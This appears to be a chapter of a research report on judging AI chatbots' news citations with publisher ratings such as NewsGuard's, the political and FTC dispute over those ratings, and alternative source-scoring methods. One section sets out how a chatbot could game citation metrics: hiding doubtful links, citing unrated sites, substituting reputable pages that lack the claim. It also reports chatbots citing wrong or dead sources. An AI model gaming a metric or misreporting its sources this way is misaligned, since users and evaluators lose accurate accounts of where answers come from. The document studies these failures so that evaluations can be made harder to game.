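The chatbot follows 41 editorial safeguards, such as citing a source for every fact. If a question touches on one of the 64,000 false claims in NewsGuard's catalogue, the chatbot cites the company's debunking. It refuses to write essays, so that students do their own writing. Stelter reports in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* that answers often link to half a dozen news sources, and that the software neither trains on publishers' articles nor reads behind paywalls. It may therefore link to a subscription newspaper's article after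 reading only the free part.

NewsGuard shares half of the revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites, based on how often it cites them. Only two sources asked to opt out. A subscription costs $6 a month in the United States and €8 in the five European countries where the service opened in September (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). NewsGuard hasn't disclosed how much it pays per citation. If a US subscriber asked 100 questions a month and each answer had six links, publishers would share $3, or half a cent per link.

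Some publishers, including The Atlantic and the French newspaper Ouest-France, also market the chatbot to their readers. Marketing partners can earn half the subscription revenue from people they bring in, so NewsGuard now has business partners among the sites it rates. There is no public evidence that this has affected a rating.

NewsGuard doesn't explain in its launch announcement or on the product's page what happens when no listed source covers a question. The best clue is a prototype the company tested in late 2025, which either debunked a false claim or reported a lack of evidence from reliable sources. Reporting a lack of evidence is a good reply to a question about an invented event. It would be misleading about a real event in a Polish town that only Polish outlets had covered, because NewsGuard has had no ratings for Polish-language sites.

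### A perfect score by construction

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 citations from NewsGuard AI and looks them up in the same version of NewsGuard's list. Every cited site is on the list with a score of at least 60, so rating coverage is 100% and the low-credibility rate is zero. Only a software fault, or a score that changed between the answer and the lookup, could change these results.

An ordinary chatbot could fail this test, so a pass is some evidence that its search engine favours sites with good standards. For NewsGuard AI, a pass shows only that the filter works. The test also can't reveal mistakes in the list. If NewsGuard wrongly gives a site 80 points, the chatbot may cite it and the test will count it as reliable. The chatbot never cites a site wrongly given 50, so that mistake doesn't appear in the results.

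The filter removes citations to low-rated sites, but it doesn't change the share of false pages among citations to highly rated ones. Publisher ratings can't measure that share.

The same reasoning applies to any chatbot that draws only on a fixed set of well-rated publishers. ChatEurope answers from articles by the 15 members of a media consortium (The Next Web, 2025). If all 15 have good ratings, its score will be perfect too.

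### Ratings inside other companies' chatbots

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) updated its browser extension to show scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension doesn't change the answer or its links, so it doesn't affect the chatbot's low-credibility rate. It has scores for about 13,000 sites, so readers see no score when a chatbot cites any other site.

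NewsGuard has also tried to sell its ratings to AI developers since February 2023, when NewsGuard (2023) announced a version of its data for training AI models. According to NewsGuard, Microsoft's Copilot was the first to get access. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) states that Copilot could use the ratings to "inform its output", which leaves open whether they ever changed which pages it cited. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* later quoted a Microsoft spokesman as saying that the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". (The Daily Wire is a conservative site that NewsGuard rates as unreliable.)

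The fullest account of current licensing is *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, from the Washington Free Beacon, another conservative critic. Anthropic and Microsoft told the site that they don't train models on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. NewsGuard doesn't name its clients, but its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said AI companies don't license its ratings of domestic news sites and had used its data only through a product called FAILSafe. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Copilot case study, which NewsGuard published about a year before FAILSafe existed.

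NewsGuard's *FAILSafe for AI* describes a database of false claims, websites and social media accounts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations. A chatbot whose developer blocked those websites would do better in tests like NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network, but it could still cite American partisan sites and health hoaxes as often as before.

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed using a full list of publisher ratings to train or filter a general-purpose chatbot. The direct evidence on what filtering does comes from small experiments.

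The prototype mentioned above is one of them. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) reports a test in which analysts put 30 prompts about Russian false claims to ten leading chatbots and to the prototype, which combined commercially available models with two filters. One filter restricted the sources by rating. The other supplied NewsGuard's debunking whenever a prompt or answer matched a claim in its database. The ten chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, and the prototype never did.

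NewsGuard tested its system on false claims of the kind it tracks, so the model probably had the answers, as in the test where DeVerna and colleagues supplied PolitiFact's verdicts. The ratings may have contributed little. The sample is also small, since a system that fails up to about 10% of the time could plausibly answer 30 prompts without an error. Testing the same model on claims missing from the database, with no filter, each filter alone, and both together, would show what the ratings add.

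Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a gentler method that moves doubtful pages down the search results instead of removing them. The program multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

**Score = similarity × reliability weight**

In an invented example, a blog post with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.45. A hospital page with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 1 scores 0.7 and moves ahead of it. In a collection of 120 health documents, the method raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. But every document had a label that let the program identify poor sources, and many sites on the open web have no such label.

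### Better scores without better answers

A developer can improve a chatbot's score without a fixed list of approved sources. Four changes would lower the low-credibility rate without improving any answer. There is no public evidence that any developer has made them for this purpose, but a training process that rewarded high publisher scores could produce them unintentionally.

In an invented example, 100 answers contain 500 factual statements with one link each. Of those links, 400 go to rated sites, including 20 that go to sites rated unreliable. The linked pages support 450 of the statements, including all 20 that link to sites rated unreliable. The developer then changes only those 20 links.

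| What happens to the 20 links | Links per answer | Rating coverage | Statements supported | Low-credibility rate, of rated citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 80% | 90% | 5% |
| The chatbot hides them | 4.8 | 79% | 86% | 0% |
| Unrated sites with the same claims replace them | 5.0 | 76% | 90% | 0% |
| Reputable pages without the claims replace them | 5.0 | 80% | 86% | 0% |
| Reputable sites' copies of the same articles replace them | 5.0 | 80% | 90% | 0% |

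**Citing less.** The chatbot can keep using doubtful pages but stop citing them. The number of citations per answer would drop noticeably if the developer cut every answer to one link, but it barely changes if the developer removes only the worst links. Groundedness is a better check if the researcher counts statements without links as unsupported. A low number of links isn't suspicious in itself, because chatbots differ widely in how many of their search results they cite.

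A company can also withhold the whole answer. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those questions stopped producing summaries. Anyone who repeated the test would find fewer failures, even if Bing's summaries of other stories were as bad as before.

**Citing unrated sites.** Only coverage changes in this case. It drops by four percentage points, which could easily come from a different mix of questions. A researcher who sees such a drop needs to read a sample of the unrated pages cited.

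A chatbot can take a claim from a doubtful site and link to a Reuters page instead. Groundedness falls if the Reuters page doesn't contain the claim, but publisher ratings can't detect the switch because the matching program checks only the domain.

The Tow Center found in February 2025 that the links chatbots give often don't lead to the original source. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked eight chatbots to name each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although a Google search for each excerpt returned the original among the first three results. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

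A made-up address on a highly rated newspaper's site gets the newspaper's full score, so a chatbot could do well on publisher ratings with links to pages that don't exist. A groundedness check would expose this only if researchers counted dead links as failures instead of dropping them. The Tow Center ran each query once, on a task few people give a chatbot, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It also didn't show that the chatbots had used worse sources than the ones they named.

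Even when an AI assistant cites a real page from a good publisher, it may misrepresent what the page says. According to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time.

**Citing a reputable copy.** If a system switches to citing a reputable site's copy of a claim that began elsewhere, none of the first three measures in the table reveals the change, because the linked page exists, supports the claim and belongs to a well-rated site. The Tow Center found harmless examples. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies of Texas Tribune articles for three of ten excerpts, although Perplexity has a partnership with the Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

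These were copies of ordinary journalism, and the link got the wrong publisher's score. A doubtful story republished on a portal would get the portal's good score in the same way. To catch that, someone has to trace the claim to where it first appeared and judge the original publisher. This takes far longer than looking up a domain, so it's practical only for a sample.

### How publishers can adapt

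Publishers can work towards a better score too, since NewsGuard explains its criteria and their weights publicly in several languages.

The Washington Free Beacon's own rating is 80 points out of 100. It lost 7.5 points because its ownership details are on the terms-of-service page, where NewsGuard considers them hard to find, and 12.5 because it publishes conservative opinion without disclosing that perspective. Moving the ownership details and adding a statement of its outlook might therefore raise its rating to 100 without changing any story.

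A similar change could bring a much weaker site onto the approved list. A site that fails on responsible sourcing, corrections and all four transparency criteria scores 44.5. If it labels its advertising and names its owner, editors and writers, but doesn't improve its sourcing, it gains 25 points and reaches 69.5. It would then qualify for NewsGuard AI, and for payments, unless one of the other two rules excluded it.

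This is legitimate, since NewsGuard wants sites to disclose such information and readers benefit when they do. If the average score of cited sites rises, a researcher with access to scores on the separate criteria could check whether the gain came from accuracy and sourcing or from disclosure.

### Tests that are harder to prepare for

As a defence, a rater could keep some of its scores secret, and researchers could compare a chatbot's low-credibility rate on those sites with its rate on the public ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a rate of 1% on public sites and 6% on secret ones would suggest that the developer had fitted the chatbot to the list. No study of AI citations seems to have tried this. Secret scores would also conflict with NewsGuard's practice of contacting publishers and publishing its reasons. The test would not work on NewsGuard AI, because that chatbot never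 cites a site outside its approved list.

Testing against a second list is easier to arrange. NewsGuard AI could score poorly on MBFC's ratings, so the result would at least not be known in advance, and any disagreement would identify particular sites worth examining. But the lists tend to agree about the best and worst sites, and some share sources, so a system built to match one list will do fairly well on another even if it has learnt nothing more general.

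NPR's test comes closest to this approach. It checked links against five databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media compiled by organisations other than NewsGuard. The databases weren't fully independent of each other, because one builds on another.

Researchers can also use ratings that didn't exist when the developer released the system. They would save a chatbot's answers now and score the links a year later. By then, the list would include about 1,600 new sites if NewsGuard kept adding them at its earlier pace. The developer couldn't have trained the system on those ratings, though the new sites may differ from the older ones. Researchers would need to save the answers before the new ratings came out, because a chatbot with a live feed of ratings would receive them immediately.

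NPR's use of recent false narratives has the same weakness. The narratives were too new to be in many models' training data, but NewsGuard supplied them, and its FAILSafe service continuously sends such narratives to customers. A chatbot whose developer subscribed could have received the corrections before the test. Outsiders can't check this because NewsGuard keeps its client list secret.

### The case for building the list in

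Someone checking whether a news story is true has little reason to care that the chatbot's score is circular. They benefit if the list keeps propaganda out of the answer, even if researchers learn nothing from the result. A filter can also do some of the checking that most people skip.

There is some evidence that better sources lead to better answers. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his research AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Removing the questionable sources should help in those cases, even if it leaves the chatbot with little information.

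NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill goes further, saying that the approved sources and the catalogue of false claims ensure that "we don't hallucinate" (quoted in McPhee, 2026, *What I've learned*). A list of publishers can't ensure that, because a model can misread a good article, as Google's AI Overviews have done.

A closed list also has drawbacks for users. A chatbot that excludes TASS can't link to a TASS report to show what the Russian government said, and it may miss a true story that a small unrated site published first. People who choose a specialised news service may accept these limits. The same restriction in a general-purpose chatbot would exclude repair forums and company manuals that NewsGuard has never rated.

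In its launch announcement, NewsGuard reported how often leading chatbots spread false claims but gave no such rate for NewsGuard AI. An independent tester could test the same language model with and without the approved list. The tester could use true and false stories too new to be in NewsGuard's catalogue, including some that only unlisted outlets had covered. Comparing how often each version answered correctly, repeated a falsehood or gave no answer would show whether the list helps users.

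## The political dispute over NewsGuard

Chatbot scores based on NewsGuard's ratings depend on readers trusting NewsGuard, and many in the United States don't. Republican politicians and conservative publishers accuse the company of rating right-leaning outlets unfairly low. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has spent more than a year acting on a related complaint about advertising.

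### The critics' case

Conservative outlets score lower on average. In 2021 the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, reported that NewsGuard scores averaged 93 for outlets AllSides had classed as left and 66 for those it had classed as right. Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website, had a score of 20 in December 2024.

Critics also say the criteria leave too much to the analyst's judgment. The analyst must decide whether a falsehood is serious, whether a story is responsibly sourced and whether opinion is mixed into the news. Those three decisions determine 52.5 of the 100 points. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets.

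A low score can cost a publisher money, because NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers who want to keep their ads off certain sites. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, argues that most publishers couldn't survive without enough advertising, and that private groups have used this "chokepoint" for political ends. His legal argument is that competitors who agree not to advertise on a site may be colluding in an illegal boycott, even though any one of them may refuse on its own.

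Finally, NewsGuard has had a contract with the Defense Department and a $25,000 grant from the State Department, which critics describe as government support for censoring Americans.

### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard points to its published criteria and to publishers' right to comment before a rating appears. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds comparisons in which the conservative outlet scores higher: Fox News over MSNBC, the Washington Examiner over the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller over the Daily Kos. In June 2024, Fox News and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones both scored 69.5. NewsGuard also cut the New York Times's score from 100 to 87.5 that year for not separating news from opinion clearly enough.

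NewsGuard says it gets complaints from both political sides. Within a few months, one advocacy group reported that its ratings were biased against conservatives, and another reported that they were biased in favour of conservatives. This doesn't prove the ratings are neutral, since one of the groups could be right.

Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) cites NewsGuard's claim to have less than 0.1% of the market for "brand safety", the business of keeping ads away from unsuitable pages. A small seller could still have power over advertising if large ad agencies all used its list, and the FTC said it was investigating that possibility.

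### Congress and the Federal Communications Commission

Several House committees opened inquiries after Republicans took control in 2023. A staff report from the Small Business Committee in September 2024 accused NewsGuard and others of steering advertising with "an unavoidable partisan lens". The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing in early 2025. NewsGuard says that neither the Senate inquiry nor one by the House Oversight Committee went further after the company presented its evidence.

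In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and now its chairman, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), Carr called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" that must be "completely dismantled". The FCC doesn't appear to have taken formal action against NewsGuard since. But all four recipients develop AI, so the letter pressured some of the companies most likely to license the ratings for chatbots.

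### The FTC's demand for documents

The FTC has gone much further.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | The FTC demands NewsGuard's records |
| 26 September 2025 | The FTC issues its final order on the Omnicom merger |
| 6 February 2026 | NewsGuard sues the FTC |
| March 2026 | The FTC refuses to cancel its demand |
| April 2026 | The FTC settles with three more ad agencies and withdraws the demand |
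| 30 June 2026 | The FTC files a similar case and proposed settlement with a fourth, Havas |
| October 2026 | An appeals court hears NewsGuard's case |

The FTC's demand made 31 requests for information dating back to January 2018, including NewsGuard's methods, its customers' names and its correspondence with them. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages. It says its legal costs exceeded 28% of the revenue it had earned from brand-safety services since the demand arrived. In January 2026 FTC staff narrowed four of the requests and treated all but five as satisfied. The next day NewsGuard petitioned to cancel the whole demand, calling it retaliation for its journalism.

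Ferguson rejected this in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with demands outstanding, that the others hadn't published the same things, and that NewsGuard hadn't claimed to have changed its own publishing in response. The number of recipients is reasonable evidence against the idea that the FTC singled NewsGuard out, but it doesn't rule out a political motive, because an agency could choose a whole group of targets for their views. Ferguson was also judging a complaint about his own statements, and according to Columbia Gorge News he was the only commissioner who voted, because the other had recused himself.

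Courts have been sceptical of a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that a judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That October, an appeals court voted two to one to leave the block in place.

### What the Omnicom order prohibits

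The FTC allowed Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the six largest advertising groups, to merge on condition that the new company accept limits on how it buys advertising space. The June 2025 draft of those limits dealt with publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected in a public comment that the draft didn't cover NewsGuard.

The final version, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, extends the ban to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and to journalistic standards set by a third party. It doesn't name NewsGuard, but the wording closely describes what NewsGuard sells. For ten years, Omnicom may not use such lists or ratings to decide where its clients' ads go in the United States.

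The order makes an exception for lists developed "at the express direction" of a particular client. An advertiser can therefore still ask Omnicom to avoid low-rated sites, but Omnicom can't offer one client's list to another. Omnicom must also report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists based on political ideology. NewsGuard says the order effectively bars Omnicom from using its services. That slightly overstates what the order says, but NewsGuard could lose most of its potential business with an agency if it is dropped from the agency's standard service.

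In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 on a common brand-safety standard. The FTC said that firms like NewsGuard had used the "misinformation" label to cut off money to disfavoured political views. NewsGuard, which was not a defendant, replied that it doesn't work with the three agencies, although Publicis is one of its investors. All three agencies accepted terms like Omnicom's, and Havas followed. Orders of this kind now bind all of the former "Big Six", and the courts have approved the four newer orders.

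### The lawsuits in late 2026

In its suit, NewsGuard asks a federal court in Washington to declare the demand and the Omnicom condition unconstitutional. The FTC withdrew the demand in mid-April, telling the court that its settlement with the three agencies had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". R Street Institute celebrated the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win*. NewsGuard said the settlement had worsened its position by closing off more potential customers.

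Judge Dabney Friedrich called the FTC's demands "exceedingly broad" in March but later refused to issue a preliminary injunction. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a NewsGuard lawyer said the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm. NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again, but it appealed immediately. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also asked about harm. They don't appear to have ruled by early December, so no court has decided whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard.

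The main suit against NewsGuard came from Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, which sued for defamation in 2023. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025. The court described NewsGuard's criteria as "apolitical", but it was ruling on defamation and didn't examine whether analysts apply the criteria equally to left- and right-leaning sites. In a separate case, the Daily Wire, the Federalist and the state of Texas sued the State Department over its grant to NewsGuard, and a judge allowed the suit to proceed.

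### Why average scores can't settle it

The 27-point gap in the Media Research Center's figures has at least two possible parts:

**Gap in average scores = real gap in reliability + gap caused by rater bias**

The gap in average scores could come entirely from bias, entirely from real differences in reliability, or from any mixture of the two, and the size of the gap isn't enough to tell which. The gap also depends on which outlets are included. Adding ten obscure conspiracy sites to the right-leaning group would lower its average even if NewsGuard didn't change how it judges any outlet.

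NewsGuard's comparisons of individual outlets have the same weakness. Suppose MSNBC deserves a score 20 points lower than Fox News, and NewsGuard unfairly takes 10 points off every conservative outlet. Fox News would still score 10 points higher.

Bias can also enter through the criteria, even if every analyst applies them fairly. The Washington Free Beacon lost 12.5 points for publishing conservative opinion without disclosing its perspective. If conservative outlets are more likely than others to omit this disclosure, the rule will lower their average score. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a measure of reliability should include disclosure.

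To separate the two parts, a researcher needs a measure of reliability that doesn't come from NewsGuard:

**Score = a + b × independent reliability + c × right-leaning**

Here "right-leaning" is 1 for a conservative outlet and 0 for any other. If c is clearly negative, conservative outlets score lower than other outlets that are equally reliable. But NewsGuard's critics accuse professional fact-checkers of the same bias, so using fact-checkers' verdicts as the independent measure won't persuade many of those critics.

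### What politically balanced groups think

Some researchers have therefore asked ordinary people to judge news sources. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked 1,980 Americans in two surveys how much they trusted 60 news sites, a mix of mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and publishers of fake news. The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight and compared the results with ratings from eight professional fact-checkers, which Lin and colleagues later included in their comparison of lists.

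The correlation was 0.90. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them far more than the other two kinds of site. This result would be hard to get if the experts' ratings mainly reflected liberal politics.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Conservative users shared far more links to low-quality sites than liberal users did, both when politically balanced groups of lay people rated the sites and even when only Republican lay people did. The study measured what people shared, not how NewsGuard scores publishers, but it is good evidence that part of the difference between left and right is real.

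Neither study rules out a moderate bias. Suppose sites' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and a rater takes 10 points off half of them for political reasons unrelated to quality. The correlation between the fair and the biased scores would still be about 0.99, because the differences between good and terrible sites are much larger than the bias. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore consistent with a bias of this size or larger.

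Lay people are also imperfect judges. They tend to distrust sites they haven't heard of, which hurts small publishers whatever their quality. The 60 sites included many easy cases, and the surveys compared lay people with fact-checkers, not with NewsGuard. NewsGuard agrees closely with Ad Fontes's politically mixed panels on Fox News and Breitbart, which is reassuring, but these are only two of the most disputed outlets, and hundreds of others remain unchecked by this comparison.

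Bias is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, but the evidence doesn't rule out a bias of five or ten points, which would be enough to move an outlet across the 60-point threshold.

### What this means for AI developers and evaluators

A bias of that size would probably make little difference to most published measurements of AI citations. In Yang's data, clearly right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any provider's news citations. Even if all those citations had been wrongly counted as low-quality, correcting the error would lower Perplexity's low-quality rate of 10.3% by less than 2 percentage points. The effect could be much larger in a test about elections, where partisan outlets come up more often.

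Bias matters more when a developer builds the ratings into a product. If a filter removed every site scoring below 60, a conservative site that deserved 62.5 but got 57.5 would be left out of every answer.

The FTC's advertising orders cover media buying and don't restrict the use of ratings in AI. The FTC's case depends on an agreement between competitors, so a developer that chooses a list by itself faces less legal risk than several that adopt one together. The law firm Proskauer draws lessons from the April settlement for industry initiatives on politically sensitive subjects, which could include the shared list of state-attributed sources that Maristany de las Casas recommends to AI companies. A list limited to foreign governments' outlets would be easier to defend than one that grades American newspapers, but developers would still be wise to take legal advice first.

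A developer acting alone faces some risk too. In July 2026 the FTC was taking comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI. Masnick (2026), who opposes the proposal, predicts in the Techdirt post *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* that the agency will use the statement to punish answers it considers "woke". A company that ranked news sources by NewsGuard score would be an obvious target for such a complaint, which may be one reason AI companies say so little about whether they use the ratings.

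Evaluators have less to fear from regulators, but buying the data isn't entirely private. Even in the narrowed version of its demand, the FTC asked NewsGuard to identify organisations that used its reliability ratings, which could have included universities and AI companies.

Their larger problem is choosing a list that readers will accept. The public version of PC1 leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, so using it avoids an argument about the company. But it won't persuade someone who distrusts expert ratings in general. Showing that both lists give similar results, as DeVerna and colleagues did, won't persuade that person either.

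A more direct test is to assume the critics are right and recalculate. A researcher could add 10 points to every right-leaning outlet's score, repeat the count, and publish both results with the names of the outlets that crossed the cutoff score. If the chatbots rank in the same order both times, the dispute over NewsGuard doesn't affect that finding. Otherwise, readers can look at the outlets that changed the order and judge for themselves.

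## Judging sources without a publisher list

Disputes about NewsGuard's politics are one reason to look for other ways of judging sources. Another is that in several studies, most of the links went to sites the list didn't rate. Researchers have tried sorting sources by type, estimating reliability from the links between news sites, and asking language models for ratings. Most of these methods still need the existing lists for training or testing.

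### Sorting sources by type

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests AI answers about politics and current events. It comes from Forum AI, the company behind the election study in which 90% of answers failed. To grade the sources an answer cites, a model extracts them and sorts each into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags media outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised.

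Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the rules in long interviews. A second group of specialists applied the rules to real answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Revising the rules raised the specialists' agreement on source type from 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The researchers then turned the rules into instructions for GPT-5.2. They compared its judgements with the experts' on about 230 items, and an AI coding agent proposed changes to the instructions where the two disagreed. On about 150 new items, GPT-5.2 chose the same type as the experts 79% of the time and agreed with them on the state-control flag 97% of the time.

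A fixed formula converts the types and flags into a score from 0 to 100. Forum AI hasn't published the formula, so outsiders can't tell whether a model lost points for citing Reddit or for citing Russian state television. Answers without any sources don't count. The test put 3,135 prompts to four models in May 2026, with web search available:

| Model | Average source score | Answers with no false claim |
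|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% |

The model with the best sources was one of the least accurate. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but Agnoli and colleagues also found almost no connection between source quality and answer quality.

The score uses only the type and the flag, so it can't distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one. Reuters and a tabloid that often prints false stories would presumably both count as journalistic. The Kalamazoo Beacon might too, unless the judge detected that it covers only one candidate.

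Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar funds, shows how far the state-control flag can differ from a publisher rating. Wilde and colleagues name it as an example of a state-controlled outlet, alongside RT and China's Xinhua, while PC1 places it among high-quality outlets. Both can be right, because PC1 mostly reflects how raters judge an outlet's accuracy and journalistic standards, while the flag is about who can influence what it publishes. The flag matters more than the accuracy rating for a story about Qatar's government, but less for a report on an earthquake in Chile. Assigning the flag also takes judgement, since Wilde and colleagues count the BBC and Deutsche Welle as independent even though both receive public money. On the new items, the experts agreed less about state control (0.69) than about source type (0.83).

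Seo and colleagues object more broadly that most measures of source quality treat it as a fixed property of a page, although a page can suit one question and not another. Forum AI plans to deduct points when a source is cited outside its field of competence, but doesn't do so yet. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each cited page instead of its publisher, using eight measures that include relevance to the question, factual accuracy and freshness. It covers 3,996 sources, but from only 100 questions.

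### Scoring sites by who links to them

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, estimate a site's reliability from hyperlinks, without analyzing the text of its articles. They collected the links in 103 million news articles from 2019 to 2022 and used the English-language ones to build a network of 17,057 news sites. Sites already known to be reliable start with a score of +1, those known to be unreliable with −1 and all others with 0. The scores then spread along the links.

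The researchers tried four versions. The simplest of the successful ones scores a site by who links to it:

**Score = own label + γ × sum of (share of each linking site's links that go to this site × that linking site's score)**

γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far scores spread through links. In an invented example with γ at 0.3, a newspaper that scores 1 sends 2% of its links to an unlabelled site, and a hoax site that scores −1 sends 10% of its links there. The unlabelled site's score is 0.3 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.024. Any site with a score of zero or below counts as unreliable. The site then passes part of its own score to the sites it links to, and the program repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

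The rankings from this version had a correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores for 85 sites, but the program had already received labels for those sites. Without those labels the correlation was 0.67, which is the fairer figure for a site that nobody has rated. PageRank, the formula on which Google built its search engine, measures only a site's prominence in the network, and its correlation was 0.54.

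The method is much better at recognising good sites than bad ones. In a test on 400 sites, every site that the four versions of the method marked as unreliable had a poor or mixed rating, but each version found only 22% to 39% of such sites. The network of links included 67% of the reliable sites the researchers had labels for, but only 12% of the unreliable ones. A new site is missing until others link to it, so this method would not have much shortened the wait for a rating of the Pravda network.

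The labels came mostly from MBFC, with others from Wikipedia, NewsGuard and lists of fake-news sites. The method therefore extends existing raters' judgements, and any biases in them, to more sites. When Xu and colleagues used these scores to check their comparison of Google's AI Overviews with ordinary results, the check was not fully independent of PC1 either. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) adapts the method to predict factual reporting and political bias separately.

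Burdisso and colleagues didn't test whether someone could manipulate the scores, but the formula suggests how. Someone could buy a small newspaper with a good label and point all its links to a propaganda site. This would add 0.3 to that site's score, while the large newspaper in the example above adds only 0.006. A hoax site could similarly lower the score of a small honest competitor by linking only to that competitor. Creating a thousand new sites that link to each other would have no effect, because they would all start at zero and have nothing to pass on.

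When a reliable newspaper links to a Pravda article to expose it, the link also raises the network's score, much as such links may help the network in search results.

One of the other versions scores a site by the sites it links to. A propaganda site could easily game this by linking to the BBC in every article. This version was also the least accurate, with a correlation of 0.30 on sites without labels.

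### Asking language models for ratings

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about publishers, so a researcher can ask one how credible a site is. Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025) did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. They gave each model the addresses of 7,523 sites and asked it to rate each site from 0 to 1, or −1 for an unfamiliar site.

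The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with expert ratings from the PC1 list. Only 40.9% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate little-known sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. For example, five models confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with aldf.org, the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Models are therefore least useful for obscure sites, which are also the most likely to be missing from the lists.

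Yang and Menczer also assigned the models the identity of a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent, and compared their ratings of 2,683 sites with the experts' ratings. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites as Republicans, and eight favoured left-leaning sites as Democrats. Seven showed a significant liberal bias when given no identity. The Independent identity gave the closest match to the experts. Averaging the ratings across identities did about as well, much as politically balanced groups of people come close to the fact-checkers' ratings.

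"Bias" here means a difference from the expert ratings. Someone who thinks those ratings are unfair to conservative outlets would conclude that the models' liberal bias is larger than Yang and Menczer report. The experiment also raises the practical problem that a chatbot that adapts to a user's politics might change which publishers it rates as trustworthy.

### Newer models

Two studies from July 2026 suggest that newer models have not solved these problems. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The models' reliability ratings of 132 news sites had a correlation of 0.41 with PC1. The sites differed from Yang and Menczer's, so this result doesn't mean that models have become worse.

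Their main experiment tested whether what models have learned about sources affects their answers. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. If models take the source into account, their answers should move further towards the figure when the site is more reliable. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at judging whether a figure was close to the truth, but no better at taking the source into account.

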